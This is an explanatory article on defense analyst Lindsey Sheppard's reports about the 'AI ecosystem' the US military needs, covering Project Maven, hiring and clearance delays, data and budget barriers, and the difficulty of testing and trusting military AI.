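# Lindsey Sheppard on the AI ecosystem and US national security

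## Sheppard's path to defense policy and the 2018 report on the AI ecosystem

Lindsey R. Sheppard is an aerospace engineer who became a defense technology analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and later an official at the US Department of Defense (called the Department of War since September 2025). She studies what armed forces need before artificial intelligence (AI) is of much use to them. In a November 2018 CSIS report, Sheppard and her co-author Andrew Hunter argued that whether AI works for a military depends less on the algorithm than on skilled people, usable data and computing, trust and security, and funding and policy that suit the technology. They called all of this the "AI ecosystem".

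Sheppard earned bachelor's and master's degrees in aerospace engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Before joining CSIS, she spent five years in defense research at the Georgia Tech Research Institute and the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory. ITIF's *Lindsey Sheppard*, a biography from her CSIS years, lists her fields as simulation, system architecture, radar and electronic warfare (jamming and deceiving an enemy's radars and radios). She led the systems engineering on multiyear projects that built simulations for evaluating new military technology and ways of deploying it. CDAO's *Lindsey Sheppard*, a later official biography from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, adds that she led several software projects in those years. Systems engineers make parts from different teams work together as one machine, and the 2018 report takes a similar approach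 to AI.

### Machine learning and Project Maven

AI research began in 1956, and many of the early systems followed rules written by hand, so they could handle only the cases their programmers had thought of. To find trucks in aerial video this way, a programmer would have to describe a truck from above, from the side, in shadow and half under a tree. With machine learning, people instead label thousands of images by whether they contain a truck. The software predicts the label for each image, compares its prediction with the actual label, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough rounds, it can pick out trucks in unlabeled images. Its accuracy depends heavily on the examples, and it may miss a truck in snow if none of the training images showed one.

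The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a briefing for members of Congress, dates the AI boom to about 2010 and attributes it to large datasets, better learning methods and faster computers. It classes every AI system of the time as "narrow", meaning good at one kind of problem, such as playing a game or recognizing images. But the underlying methods carry over from civilian to military work. A later edition notes that image recognition algorithms can be trained to find cats in YouTube videos or terrorist activity in drone footage from Syria.

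The Pentagon most wanted help with drone footage. AIwire's *Algorithms at War* (2017) describes analysts who spent hours each day watching video for threats, which military leaders considered a poor use of the analysts' skills. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, US spy planes and satellites collected more raw data every day than the Defense Department's entire workforce could analyze in a lifetime. The volume of data has since grown. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an executive at the satellite company Maxar, who told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

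The Pentagon responded with Project Maven, a program to use machine learning for the first review of surveillance video. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, traces it to an officer, Drew Cukor. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, liked the idea and asked for a demonstration. One of Cukor's colleagues went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object came into view. The demonstration convinced Work, who approved the project in April 2017.

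Congress provided funding within two months. The team's first product was an algorithm that recognized objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. It took six months to research and develop, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, and the team sent it to the Middle East in December. So by 2018 the Pentagon had one clear success with modern AI, and the natural question was how to get more.

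### How the CSIS team wrote the report

CSIS released *Artificial Intelligence and National Security: The Importance of the AI Ecosystem* on November 5, 2018. The congressional briefing with the same main title is a separate document. Hunter and Sheppard wrote the report with Robert Karlen, a research intern, and Leonardo Balieiro. Hunter, who ran the CSIS group that studies the defense industry, directed the project. He had earlier served as a senior government executive, from 2011 to 2014, according to Federal News Network's *Interviews with leaders*. Thales USA, the American arm of the French defense and electronics company Thales, paid for the work.

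The team gathered its material through a series of working roundtables with members of the defense community, according to the project's web page, CSIS's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*. The roundtables covered how to think about AI applications, national security investment in the face of global competition, obstacles to adoption, managing AI once it is in operation, and other countries' approaches. Hunter later said that fitting so many topics under one concept had been a challenge, in an interview for *Nurturing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an article from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. The team settled on the "AI ecosystem" as that concept. It organizes what experts told the team, who did not derive it from data on which AI projects had succeeded and which had failed.

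In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, Hunter, Sheppard and colleagues wrote that excitement about AI in government and business had obscured how much supporting capability it needs. They divided that capability into four parts.

### The four parts of the ecosystem

AI projects need skilled people and managers who understand the technology. A project like Maven needs people who know what matters in a drone video and people who know how to train a model, and they are seldom the same people. The engineers build the software, and the analysts keep it from learning to find the wrong things. Managers need to understand the technology because machine learning systems tend to perform badly at first. The report's conclusions, which Thales published in summary, include the warning that users will succeed only through experiment and "early sub-optimal performance". A commander who expects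 a finished product may cancel the project before anyone can improve it.

Sheppard gave an example of a subtler failure at a panel in May 2019, recorded in Hudson Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2019). The chief data officer of Special Operations Command had argued for rewarding programming skills, then added that "we need to let the nerds get promoted". To Sheppard, the joke meant that the organization as a whole did not yet value those skills. It could buy cloud computing and the best sensors without changing its culture.

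**Data and computing.** Here the report means the ability to capture, handle and exploit data, along with the necessary databases and networks. Maven's team had a great advantage because the Pentagon had a huge stock of video from years of drone flights. An office without such a stock has nothing to train a model on. An office may also be unable to use data it owns. Hunter told INFORMS that classified data sets tend to sit in separate, closely guarded organizations, and called for much more sharing. Even widely accessible data need preparation. Ryan Lewis, whose laboratory at the government-backed investment firm In-Q-Tel trained software to read satellite images, said at the report's launch that the choice of labels affects which questions researchers can later answer. For example, if labelers mark every vehicle as "vehicle", the model will not learn to tell a truck from a tank.

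**Trust, security and reliability.** Analysts who have no grounds for trusting a system will either ignore it or trust it too much, and an enemy who knows how it works may be able to fool it. Maven's planners had made these problems less pressing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow, data-rich problem where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster.

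**Funding and policy.** The 2018 report groups investment with the rules that govern AI, including ethical standards. Maven had the support of a deputy secretary and received money from Congress almost at once. A project without such a patron can produce an impressive demonstration and then wait for a budget, as could easily have happened to the $120,000 model with its white dot.

Maven partly supports the claim that algorithms matter less than their surroundings. In *AI is a national security priority*, a 2019 opinion article in The Hill, Sheppard attributed the project's success to the existing trove of data and to good timing, since image recognition had by then become good enough. She placed it among several early successes in fields where parts of the ecosystem already existed. But the second reason is about the algorithm, and the same store of video would have done little for a team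 in 2007. The claim therefore holds once algorithms have passed a certain threshold, which by 2018 they had done for only some military problems.

Maven also complicates the report's argument because its success could suggest that a determined group with a powerful patron can work around missing parts of the ecosystem. A small team went from approval to a working product in eight months, without waiting for the government to reform its hiring, clearances or budgets. Sheppard called such protected groups "incubators" and saw them as a sensible way to begin, but they work best where the data are already available. The later history of imagery analysis gives her some support, since Maven's early success did not by itself change how agencies worked. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from SCSP, a think tank on technology and security, calls Maven the most significant American effort to break with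 an old pattern, in which agencies gathered their feeds into two-dimensional dashboards but never turned their analysts' skill into models and well-organized data.

CSIS's later *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, which draws on about six years of Pentagon projects, lists the needs of military AI as mission, data, computing infrastructure, technical talent, end-user feedback and budget. Most of these match parts of the 2018 ecosystem under different names. The later list adds mission and feedback but has no separate heading for trust and security. Maven had a very clear mission, but an organization could build all four parts of the 2018 ecosystem without a particular problem in mind. Sheppard seems to have seen this danger, because in her article in The Hill she asks agencies to start from problems and people.

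### The debt that comes due before AI works

"Technical debt" is programmers' term for the extra work that a shortcut creates later. Hunter and Sheppard's team applied the idea to whole organizations. Most organizations, public and private, were in CSIS's words "woefully underinvested" in the structures on which AI depends. The missing investment acts as a debt that an organization has to pay off before AI will work.

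Suppose a military depot wants software to predict which helicopter parts will fail. Its repair records are in three databases, two of which use different numbers for the same part, and the oldest records are on paper. Before anyone can train a model, the depot has to scan the paper, reconcile the part numbers, get permission to combine the databases, and find somebody who can do all this. None of this work is AI, and the vendor's quote for the prediction software doesn't include it. A depot that has kept good records for twenty years can have the same software running far sooner.

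The argument explains why two organizations can buy the same product and get very different results. It also gives officials a reason to fund things that show no quick return, which are hard to defend in a budget. Sheppard made the same case in The Hill, comparing the ecosystem to a garden that needs tending before it yields anything.

The debt metaphor has a weakness. A borrower knows how much he owes, but the report's published conclusions give no estimate of the debt, for the Pentagon or for any one office, and no way to tell when an organization has reduced it enough. An official who takes "up-front" literally could spend ten years on databases and never field a model. That would also conflict with the report's advice to learn through experiment and poor early results, since the first attempt at a model often shows which data are missing. Maven and Sheppard's remarks about incubators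 both suggest a workable order, which is to begin where the debt is small and address the rest as each new problem requires it.

### Why the report advises spreading bets

Hunter and colleagues described AI as "highly problem-specific and context-dependent". Progress in one field had proved extremely hard to carry over to another, even a closely related one. For example, CNAS (2017), a security think tank, noted in the month Maven was first deployed that the system was good at monitoring drone video and useless for anything else. Such a model learns the patterns in its training examples. Satellite images show trucks from higher up, at a different angle and in less detail than drone video does, so a team that wants to search satellite images needs new examples and a good deal of new work.

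The advice to "spread bets" follows from this premise and from the field still being young. If a method that works on one problem may fail on the next, and nobody can yet tell which methods will last, a government that relies on one supplier is likely to be wrong about most of its problems. The report therefore urged the government to deal with small and medium-sized data science firms as well as the giants of the technology and defense industries. The $120,000 demonstration that a startup built for Maven was about the right size for such a bet. Hunter also wanted variety in the methods, and told INFORMS that "we shouldn't limit our imaginations to the way machine learning is done today".

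This reasoning was sound for 2018, but the published conclusions omit a drawback. Every additional supplier brings its own data formats and software to maintain, and somebody has to make them work together. An organization that adds suppliers carelessly will increase the debt that the report recommends reducing. The argument also relies on the premise that AI does not transfer between problems, which general-purpose models have since seriously challenged.

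### The recommendations

Several recommendations concern people and money, including reforming the government's hiring authorities and processing security clearances so that key employees can enter government and contractors can get access to the work. A data scientist who has to wait many months for permission to see the data will often take another job. At the launch, Erin Hawley of DataRobot, a machine learning software company, proposed using AI on the clearance backlog. A model trained on past decisions would sort applicants into those likely to pass and those who needed a closer look. This would have saved time, but a model trained this way also learns past investigators' mistakes.

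The report also recommends that the government change how it budgets for software. Sheppard explained in The Hill that developers measure progress on hardware in years, but on software in weeks and months. A budget designed for buying ships assumes that the buyer knows at the start what the finished product will be. But software, especially machine learning, improves through repeated changes after people start using it.

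Sheppard and her co-authors wanted the federal government to fund early-stage research that companies would neglect because it brings no quick profit, and tools to establish that AI is reliable enough for government use. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center, cited an estimate of about $30 billion a year for AI research and development, with Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and IBM dominating the American share. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Homeland Security spent substantially less. Since the government could not realistically outspend these companies, it had most to gain from funding the work they left undone.

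The advice on other countries is both defensive and cooperative. The United States should protect its own private AI sector, and those of its partners, from attacks and from "detrimental investment", meaning foreign investment that would harm them. It should also pool resources with allies, starting with those that already share its objectives, equipment and agreements to exchange data, and develop these ties with others over time. This follows from the rest of the argument, because if data are the scarce ingredient, an ally whose aircraft record data in the same format is more useful for this purpose than one that only has good laboratories.

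### How far the evidence goes

The conclusions rest on the judgment of people who knew the field. Their judgment is useful, particularly on questions such as why a clearance delay ends a project, where the people involved know more than any data set would show. But it cannot establish how much each part of the ecosystem matters. That would require comparing the staff, data and money of many AI projects, including ones that failed. Without such a comparison, a failed project always seems to confirm the theory, because one can nearly always find a weak part of its ecosystem.

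Others were reaching similar conclusions. On December 4, 2018, a month after the launch, Sheppard took part in a panel on national AI strategy at the Center for Data Innovation, a research group within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). The panel accompanied a new report by Joshua New with 40 recommendations to Congress and the administration. ITIF's *U.S. Must Adopt National AI Strategy, New Report Warns* (2018) quotes New on the need for "a healthy ecosystem of AI companies", together with skills, data and organizations free to use AI. The two reports broadly agree, but New had a national economy in mind, while Hunter and Sheppard mostly used "ecosystem" to mean what a single organization needs, although they also used it for the country's private AI sector. Even in a country with the world's strongest AI industry, an agency may lack some of what it needs, such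 as digital repair records.

Thales, which sponsored the report, calls it independent. In the same press release, its American chief executive, Alan Pellegrini, describes the company as "a global player in AI" and says that supporting the report helps it take part in the discussion. Some of the advice would suit Thales well. It is a French group with an American subsidiary, so it gains if Washington works more closely with allies, and it also gains if governments demand explainable AI, which it advertises. Other advice suits it less, notably the call to give work to smaller data science firms. There is no sign that Thales shaped the findings, and people it did not pay also support the central claim. Such funding is more likely to affect the choice of subject. A company that sells AI has little reason to pay for a study of whether the Pentagon should buy less of it, and the report assumes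 that adoption is the goal.

The greater difficulty for an official in 2018 was choosing which recommendations to carry out on a limited budget. The list of conclusions that Thales and INFORMS both printed does not estimate what each recommendation would cost or rank them by priority. Clearance reform needs the cooperation of several agencies and perhaps of Congress, while a single office can start cleaning up its own database immediately.

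## Sheppard's advice of 2019 and 2020 on what slows the Pentagon's use of AI

In February 2019, three months after CSIS released its report, the Pentagon published a summary of its first AI strategy. The strategy called for human-centered adoption, fast delivery, a better-trained technical workforce, partnerships at home and abroad, and American leadership in ethical and safe use. The Pentagon had created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 to carry it out and placed it under the chief information officer. According to CNAS's *Institutional Roadblocks to the Defense Department's Adoption of AI* (2020), the strategy made the JAIC the hub for "synchronizing DoD AI activities across all DoD Components", meaning the armed services and defense agencies. The JAIC became part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022.

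### What Sheppard asked of agencies in 2019

Sheppard welcomed the strategy, along with an executive order on AI that the White House issued around the same time. In The Hill, she wrote that both documents rightly advanced the idea of an AI ecosystem. But they left the work to individual departments and agencies, and she proposed judging them by their investments. Defense research and development had been shrinking as a share of the Pentagon's budget for eight years, while AI's share had grown for four or five.

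Sheppard wanted agencies to pay for training, internships and fellowships. She cited the Air Force as a good example because it was beginning to treat programming languages like foreign languages, with extra pay and suitable assignments for skilled coders. She warned that collecting more data was not enough, and that agencies also had to balance security against access, keep the data clean and control how new data came in. She also wanted a faster way to buy software.

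These recommendations are sensible, but following them is weak evidence that an agency is serious. An agency could fund a few fellowships and buy a data platform without ever using AI, and Sheppard named no amounts or deadlines that would reveal the failure.

Sheppard also wrote for FedTech, a magazine on government technology (*Articles By Lindsey R. Sheppard*). In a July 2019 article listed in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, she warned that the federal workforce and its mission would fall behind unless the government learned to deploy AI effectively.

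### The 2020 brief

By April 2020 Sheppard was more critical, as she showed in *Accelerating the Defense Department's AI Adoption* (2020), a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank. She wrote that the department had plenty of AI initiatives. The Army had an AI task force, the Air Force had published an AI strategy, and the Navy and Marine Corps were working on unmanned systems that could learn. But she thought none of this had fixed the underlying problems. AI was common only where the Pentagon had a lot of data and either demanding analysis or repetitive work, as in Project Maven.

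The brief divides the ecosystem slightly differently from the 2018 report, into technology, people, computing infrastructure, data and policy, and discusses budgets separately. Under technology, Sheppard complained that the Pentagon had no system for testing the security of machine learning, and that its purchasing process assumed a product was ready for use on delivery. If the contract ends at delivery, nobody is responsible for retraining the software as new data arrive and new weaknesses are found.

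### People

The Pentagon knew that it lacked people who understood AI, but the managers responsible for hiring them often knew too little to assess a candidate. Such a manager may be unable to tell which of two résumés listing the same methods came from somebody who has built working systems and which came from somebody who has taken a course. It was also unclear where in the department the new employees would work. An engineer who joins an office without data or a problem to solve will probably not stay long.

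Sheppard pointed out that the Pentagon was competing for staff with foreign employers as well as American companies, which usually paid more and offered greater flexibility.

Some of the resistance came from inside the defense community. People who opposed bringing in new skills often relied on stereotypes about engineers, especially that "cyber" people dislike hierarchy and so could never fit into a bureaucratic department. Sheppard considered these arguments exaggerated. She had made a related point in 2019 about the joke that the military should let its "nerds" get promoted. In both cases she relied on what she had heard people say, which cannot show how many managers thought this way or how many applicants they turned away.

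These problems also interact. Higher salaries bring in more applicants but don't help a manager choose among them, so the Pentagon could end up paying more for the wrong people.

### Computing and data

The brief's best example is Python, a programming language widely used in machine learning. The Pentagon's computers did not come with it, and employees lacked the permissions to install it. An analyst could therefore take the kind of course Sheppard had recommended in 2019 and then be unable to run any of the code at work. Such restrictions help keep employees from installing harmful software, but an approved version of Python on a protected system would address most of that concern, and the department could have provided one without buying any AI.

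Sheppard attributed the state of the department's computers largely to processes that gave leaders little incentive to update equipment and software as fast as the technology required. For example, the Pentagon used floppy disks in controlling the US nuclear arsenal until June 2019. Sheppard expected many old systems to stay in use for years, so new AI tools would have to work alongside them.

Sheppard described two problems with data. Often nobody had collected the data that an AI system would need. Data that did exist were frequently "dirty", by which she meant siloed, flawed and unstructured. Siloed data sit in one office's system, where other offices cannot get at them. Flawed data contain errors and gaps. Unstructured data, such as a mechanic's free-text notes, have no consistent fields for software to read. An office can clean up dirty data with enough labor, but if the data were never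 collected, it must install sensors or change its forms and then wait for data to accumulate.

Sheppard called the Pentagon "data-scarce", which sounds odd given Maven's store of video, but few other fields had anything like it.

### Policy and public trust

Sheppard also thought the Pentagon had fallen behind in explaining to the public how it would use AI, partly because people used "AI", "autonomy" and "automation" interchangeably. She asked whether a suicide drone differs from a cruise missile that loiters before it strikes, and whether the rule-based systems of past decades count as AI. Without agreed answers, the public could not tell how many AI projects the Pentagon had or what they cost.

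The best-known rule, Directive 3000.09, illustrates the confusion. It governs the role of humans when autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons select and engage targets. A weapon can be autonomous without using AI, and most of the uses Sheppard discussed, such as maintenance and logistics, do not involve choosing targets, so the directive does not cover most AI projects. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted general principles for ethical AI, which apply more widely. Sheppard left open whether they would reassure the technology workers, foreign governments and activists who were uneasy about companies doing AI work for the department.

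### Money and the JAIC's limited powers

The Pentagon plans its spending years in advance. In 2019 it began planning programs for fiscal years 2022 to 2026, and Sheppard estimated that the measures in the various AI strategies needed at least two years' lead time. An office that found a promising method in 2020 might have to wait until 2022 for the money to use it widely, and by then the method could be out of date.

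She also cited a survey of defense and intelligence professionals by IBM and GovLoop, an online network for government employees. Asked about the challenges of preparing data and using new technologies such as machine learning, 49 percent of respondents named budget as their primary constraint. The other possible answers were lack of skills, uncertainty about which option was best, low priority and cultural issues. Old computers, bad data and slow purchasing, which are central to Sheppard's own diagnosis, were not among them. Someone whose project had stalled because nobody could clean up the records would have had to pick "budget" or "skills". The brief omits the number of respondents and how IBM and GovLoop chose them, and IBM sells this kind of technology. The survey is decent evidence that people in these jobs often complain about money, but it does not show whether they had too little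 or got it too late, or whether a larger budget would have solved the problem.

The JAIC could do little about any of this. The strategy documents gave it no authority to allocate funding or other resources. It could encourage and support AI projects, but it could not force the Army, Navy or Air Force to start one. If two services were building much the same software, for example, the center could offer both a shared version, and both could decline. Sheppard wrote that it was unclear how the JAIC would encourage adoption under these conditions. Persuasion has one advantage, which is that a service is more likely to use a system it wanted in the first place. But persuasion works poorly on shared needs such as common data formats, where each service spends its own resources and most of the benefit goes to the others.

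### How long a clearance takes

Clearance delays are the easiest of these barriers to measure. In the middle of fiscal year 2019, a secret clearance took 234 days on average and a top secret clearance took 422. Congress had set targets of 30 and 90 days for the end of 2021, so the wait was almost eight times the target for a secret clearance and almost five times the target for a top secret one.

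Sheppard wrote that the law "requires" these times, but the U.S. Code makes them an "objective" for 90 percent of decisions. Government Executive (2019) reported the same averages for "Defense and industry applicants". October 2021 charts from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon agency that conducts most background investigations, showed that secret clearances took 112 days for this group and 77 days across all agencies. DCSA (2021) showed a similar gap for top secret clearances. A civil servant joining the JAIC may therefore have waited less than Sheppard's figures suggest.

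The figures had also improved by the time the brief came out. *How long does it take to process a security clearance* (2019), from the recruiting site ClearanceJobs, had reported a sharp drop the previous November. The newest numbers include those in ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) and, for the whole government, in the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform of government vetting.

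| Period | Cases counted | Secret (days) | Top secret (days) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-fiscal 2019 | Defense and industry | 234 | 422 | Government Executive |
| July–September 2019 | Defense and industry, fastest 90% | 181 | 295 | ClearanceJobs |
| October 2021 report | Defense and industry | 112 | 181 | DCSA |
| October–December 2025 | Industry, fastest 90% | 156 | 227 | ClearanceJobs |
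| January–March 2026 | Whole government, fastest 90% | 85 | 148 | Performance Accountability Council |
| April–June 2026 | Industry, all cases | 197 | 243 | ClearanceJobs |

At the end of 2025, waits for industry were about a third shorter than Sheppard's figure for secret clearances and almost half as long as the one for top secret, but still far above the targets. The higher numbers for spring 2026 are not proof that waits got longer, because the agency had stopped leaving out the slowest tenth of cases. For the same spring, the council projected government-wide waits of 82 days for secret and 146 days for top secret, counting only the fastest 90 percent of cases. Its own targets are now 40 and 75 days.

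The low figures for 2021 may be unreliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analyzed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 percent or more. Most of the errors came from a faulty calculation method, and much of what the government reported for 2020 to 2024 understated the real times. Part of the apparent rise since 2021 may therefore not be real.

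It has become clearer where clearance cases get stuck. ClearanceJobs reported that for industry applicants in spring 2026, investigating a secret clearance case took 59 days on average and deciding it took another 117. Hiring more investigators would do little to shorten the decision stage. The clearance agency is also trying AI. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an official describes using it "to make these little tiny decisions", which then go to a human. The whole process still took months on average that spring, so any reduction from months to hours must apply to particular steps.

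The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of workers undergoing vetting can now start work after a preliminary decision rather than wait for the final one, although only about half of agencies supplied data. This helps with recruitment, but it helps less if the work depends on classified data that the new employee may not yet see.

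### Sheppard's four recommendations

Her first recommendation was that the Pentagon modernize its computing, its software purchasing and the way it organizes its data. On software, she told it to follow an existing study by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology leaders that advises the Pentagon. This recommendation dealt mostly with dirty data and said much less about data that nobody collects, which may be the harder problem.

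Like the 2018 report, the brief urged investment where companies had little incentive to make it. Sheppard's list included the security and testing of machine learning, processors designed for AI, and "counter-AI" techniques, which protect a country's own systems and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's.

The third recommendation was that every organization with a stake in the Pentagon's AI should show a return on the money allocated for it. Sheppard expected the excitement about AI to fade, and thought the department would then have to justify its spending to itself, Congress and the public. This is good advice, but it is in tension with her argument in The Hill that the ecosystem may need time and money before it produces a return. An office that spends two years cleaning up its records has no return to show in the first year, while one that buys a flashy demonstration does. The choice of metrics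 therefore matters. A useful early measure might be how long it takes a new team to get usable data, which can improve well before any AI is in service. Sheppard asked the department to identify such metrics but did not propose any herself.

Her last recommendation, on talent, called for faster clearances, new hiring rules and a separate pay scale for technical staff. Most federal civil servants are on the General Schedule, a standard table of grades and salaries. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury's Office of Financial Research can pay outside it because they compete with banks for staff. Sheppard wanted the Pentagon to be able to do the same and to offer signing and performance bonuses, though she conceded that pay might still fall short of private salaries. She also proposed a technical career track with its own milestones, to give good engineers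 a reason to stay. Unlike higher pay alone, the track would also deal with part of the problem of placement.

### Whether the main obstacle is equipment or resistance

Four months after Sheppard's brief, Megan Lamberth and Martijn Rasser of CNAS agreed that the Pentagon lacked technical staff, citing Sheppard among others, and that it bought technology too slowly. But they considered resistance to disruptive change a particularly daunting obstacle. They cited a 2019 study by RAND, a research organization, which found that people feared AI would reduce their value to their own organization. A pilot or a personnel specialist may see AI as a threat to both job and identity.

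CNAS described two further barriers. The first was that most people in the department did not understand how AI works, so they expected too much and lost faith when it disappointed them. Vendors made this worse by overpromising and sometimes lying. The second was that people tended to stop calling a technology AI once it worked. They pictured robot weapons and overlooked the software that the military had used for decades, and CNAS said this confusion kept officials from recognizing their own successes. Sheppard had noticed the same confusion over terms but treated it mainly as a problem of public communication.

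If the shortages Sheppard lists are the main obstacle, a reluctant command that receives clean data, modern computers and trained engineers should soon be using AI. If CNAS is right, it may well leave the new tools alone. Neither side had the evidence to settle this, although Sheppard's own remarks about culture in 2019 give CNAS some support. The Python case fits both views, since a rule stopped people from installing the language, and the rule survived because nobody with authority cared enough to change it.

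Like Sheppard, CNAS asked for metrics and for promotion criteria that reward work on AI. It also proposed mandatory AI training for all personnel, especially those who buy technology, which would probably help a manager who cannot judge a résumé more than a new pay scale would. To address the JAIC's weakness, CNAS wanted the Pentagon's senior leaders to drive adoption. Sheppard had described that weakness more exactly, but none of her four recommendations would have given the center any power over the services.

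## Trust, testing and AI in nuclear forces

A command with clean data, modern computers and good engineers still has to decide when to rely on an AI system. The 2018 CSIS report treats this as a matter of trust, meaning users have good grounds for relying on the system. According to the summary of its conclusions that INFORMS printed, trust "must be met across algorithms, data and outcomes". For a model that finds trucks in drone video, this means the method has to suit the task, the training images have to resemble the drone's footage, and the detections have to be correct in use.

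According to the report, the need for transparency depends on the application. If software predicts that a helicopter pump will fail, a mechanic can open the pump and look, so he or she has little need to know the reasoning behind the prediction. An officer choosing a target usually has no such check. Carol Kuntz's *Artificial Intelligence and War*, which CSIS published in June 2025, applies the same idea to accuracy. Algorithms that scan video for possible roadside bombs don't need to be as accurate as those that help fire weapons, because analysts review what they flag without severe time pressure.

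Hunter, Sheppard and their colleagues also concluded that users must understand how an enemy could fool the system.

### The altered stop sign

In her 2020 brief, Sheppard illustrated the danger with research showing that a sticker on a stop sign could make a self-driving car's vision system mistake the sign for a speed limit sign, though a person would still recognize it. The model has learned to associate patterns of pixels with labels, but its training does not force it to rely on the features people use, such as the sign's eight sides or the word "stop". A small patch in the right place can therefore outweigh everything else in the image and cause the car to drive through the junction without stopping.

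The change can be even smaller. Kuntz cites a study in which researchers altered a photograph of an academic building so that an algorithm labeled it a dinosaur, although the two versions looked identical to the naked eye.

Examples like these explain why Sheppard wanted the Pentagon to fund verification and validation as well as security and testing. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. If the specification asks for 99 percent accuracy on clean photographs, the stop sign model could pass verification and still be unfit for streets where signs have stickers on them. Test and evaluation puts the system through realistic trials, which for a military system should include an opponent trying to fool it.

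Her argument that companies lack the incentive to do this work is less convincing for stop signs than for military systems, because a carmaker will suffer if its cars run stop signs. Few customers need to know how well a model works against an enemy's camouflage, the data needed to test it may be secret, and a bad result could lose the company a sale. If the Pentagon has no tests of its own, it depends on the vendor's, and Sheppard warned that it could not then accurately judge the quality and safety of what it was buying.

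### Why testers cannot simply run more trials

David Sparrow of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that supports the Pentagon, spoke at the launch of the 2018 report. Afterward he told INFORMS that an army, for example, may want artillery rounds that fail less than once in 10 million shots, but "you can't test a hundred million rounds".

A short calculation, which is an illustration and not Sparrow's own, gives the scale of the problem. Suppose each round fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n rounds in a row all work is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run of successes so long that it would happen at most 5 percent of the time if the rate were as high as p:

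(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is about −p, so n is about 3/p. For a failure rate of one in 10 million, the test requires 30 million rounds without a failure. A gun firing once a second, day and night, would take almost a year to fire them. If one round failed, the total would rise to about 47 million.

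Armies avoid this because engineers know from physics and chemistry how heat, cold, damp and age affect a round, so they can test fewer rounds under the worst conditions. Sparrow added that testers have no comparable theory for predicting which conditions will stress AI most. Researchers can search a particular model for weak points, as they did with the stop sign, but finding a few does not show how many remain.

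Software trials are much cheaper than firing artillery rounds, and a laboratory could run a vision model on 30 million images without destroying anything. But the calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty million frames from a few hundred drone flights amount to far fewer than 30 million independent trials, and in war the enemy helps choose the conditions. Kuntz imagines an algorithm that learns to find Russian army camps from photographs of winter exercises, when the trees are bare. The invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves and the tanks are better camouflaged. More winter photographs would make the test look more rigorous but would not show how well the algorithm works in those conditions.

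Sparrow suspected the faults might lie more in the training data than in the algorithms. He proposed "a much more aggressive experimentation program" for both development and evaluation. This fits the 2018 report's advice to expect poor early results and learn from them. However, experiments can only reveal failures that people think to provoke or happen to encounter.

### Military AI testing since Sheppard's brief

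Five years after Sheppard's brief, Kuntz found no indication that the Pentagon had department-wide metrics for AI accuracy. Some programs had excellent metrics, but these were of little use elsewhere. A soldier needs to know whether an algorithm will recognize enemy tanks, and only enemy tanks, in the current battle. A commander planning an operation has the much harder task of predicting how the algorithm will perform on a battlefield nobody has seen yet. Kuntz relied on public information, so classified work may be further along.

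Sheppard proposed that several combatant commands and the CDAO spend a few years developing competing sets of tools, and that the secretary of defense then choose the most useful. She would keep generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, out of sensitive uses, such as networks that find and fire on targets, until its errors become more manageable.

General-purpose models have made Sparrow's problem worse in one respect, because they have so many possible uses to test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a February roundtable of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Several participants called the models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. They doubted that ordinary software testing would be enough and wanted testers to evaluate people and AI together.

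Kuntz describes an experiment in which a robot was giving participants a tour of a building when a fire alarm went off and smoke came out of the hallways ahead. Clearly marked, smoke-free exits were immediately to the left. The robot told the participants that the smoky hallways were safer, and the overwhelming majority followed it. Testing the robot alone would not have shown how readily people would follow its bad advice.

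### The cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops (Military Times, 2025).

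The office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though staff cuts were only one possible reason. Staff told GAO that they had more programs to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know well, which raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

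The cuts do not directly reverse Sheppard's recommendation, because GAO was examining weapons in general and she had mainly asked for research into how to test machine learning. But better methods are of little use without independent testers to apply them, and testing AI requires specialists who are easy to lose and slow to replace. An aircraft tester who takes over a program that depends on machine learning may not know to ask where the training data came from.

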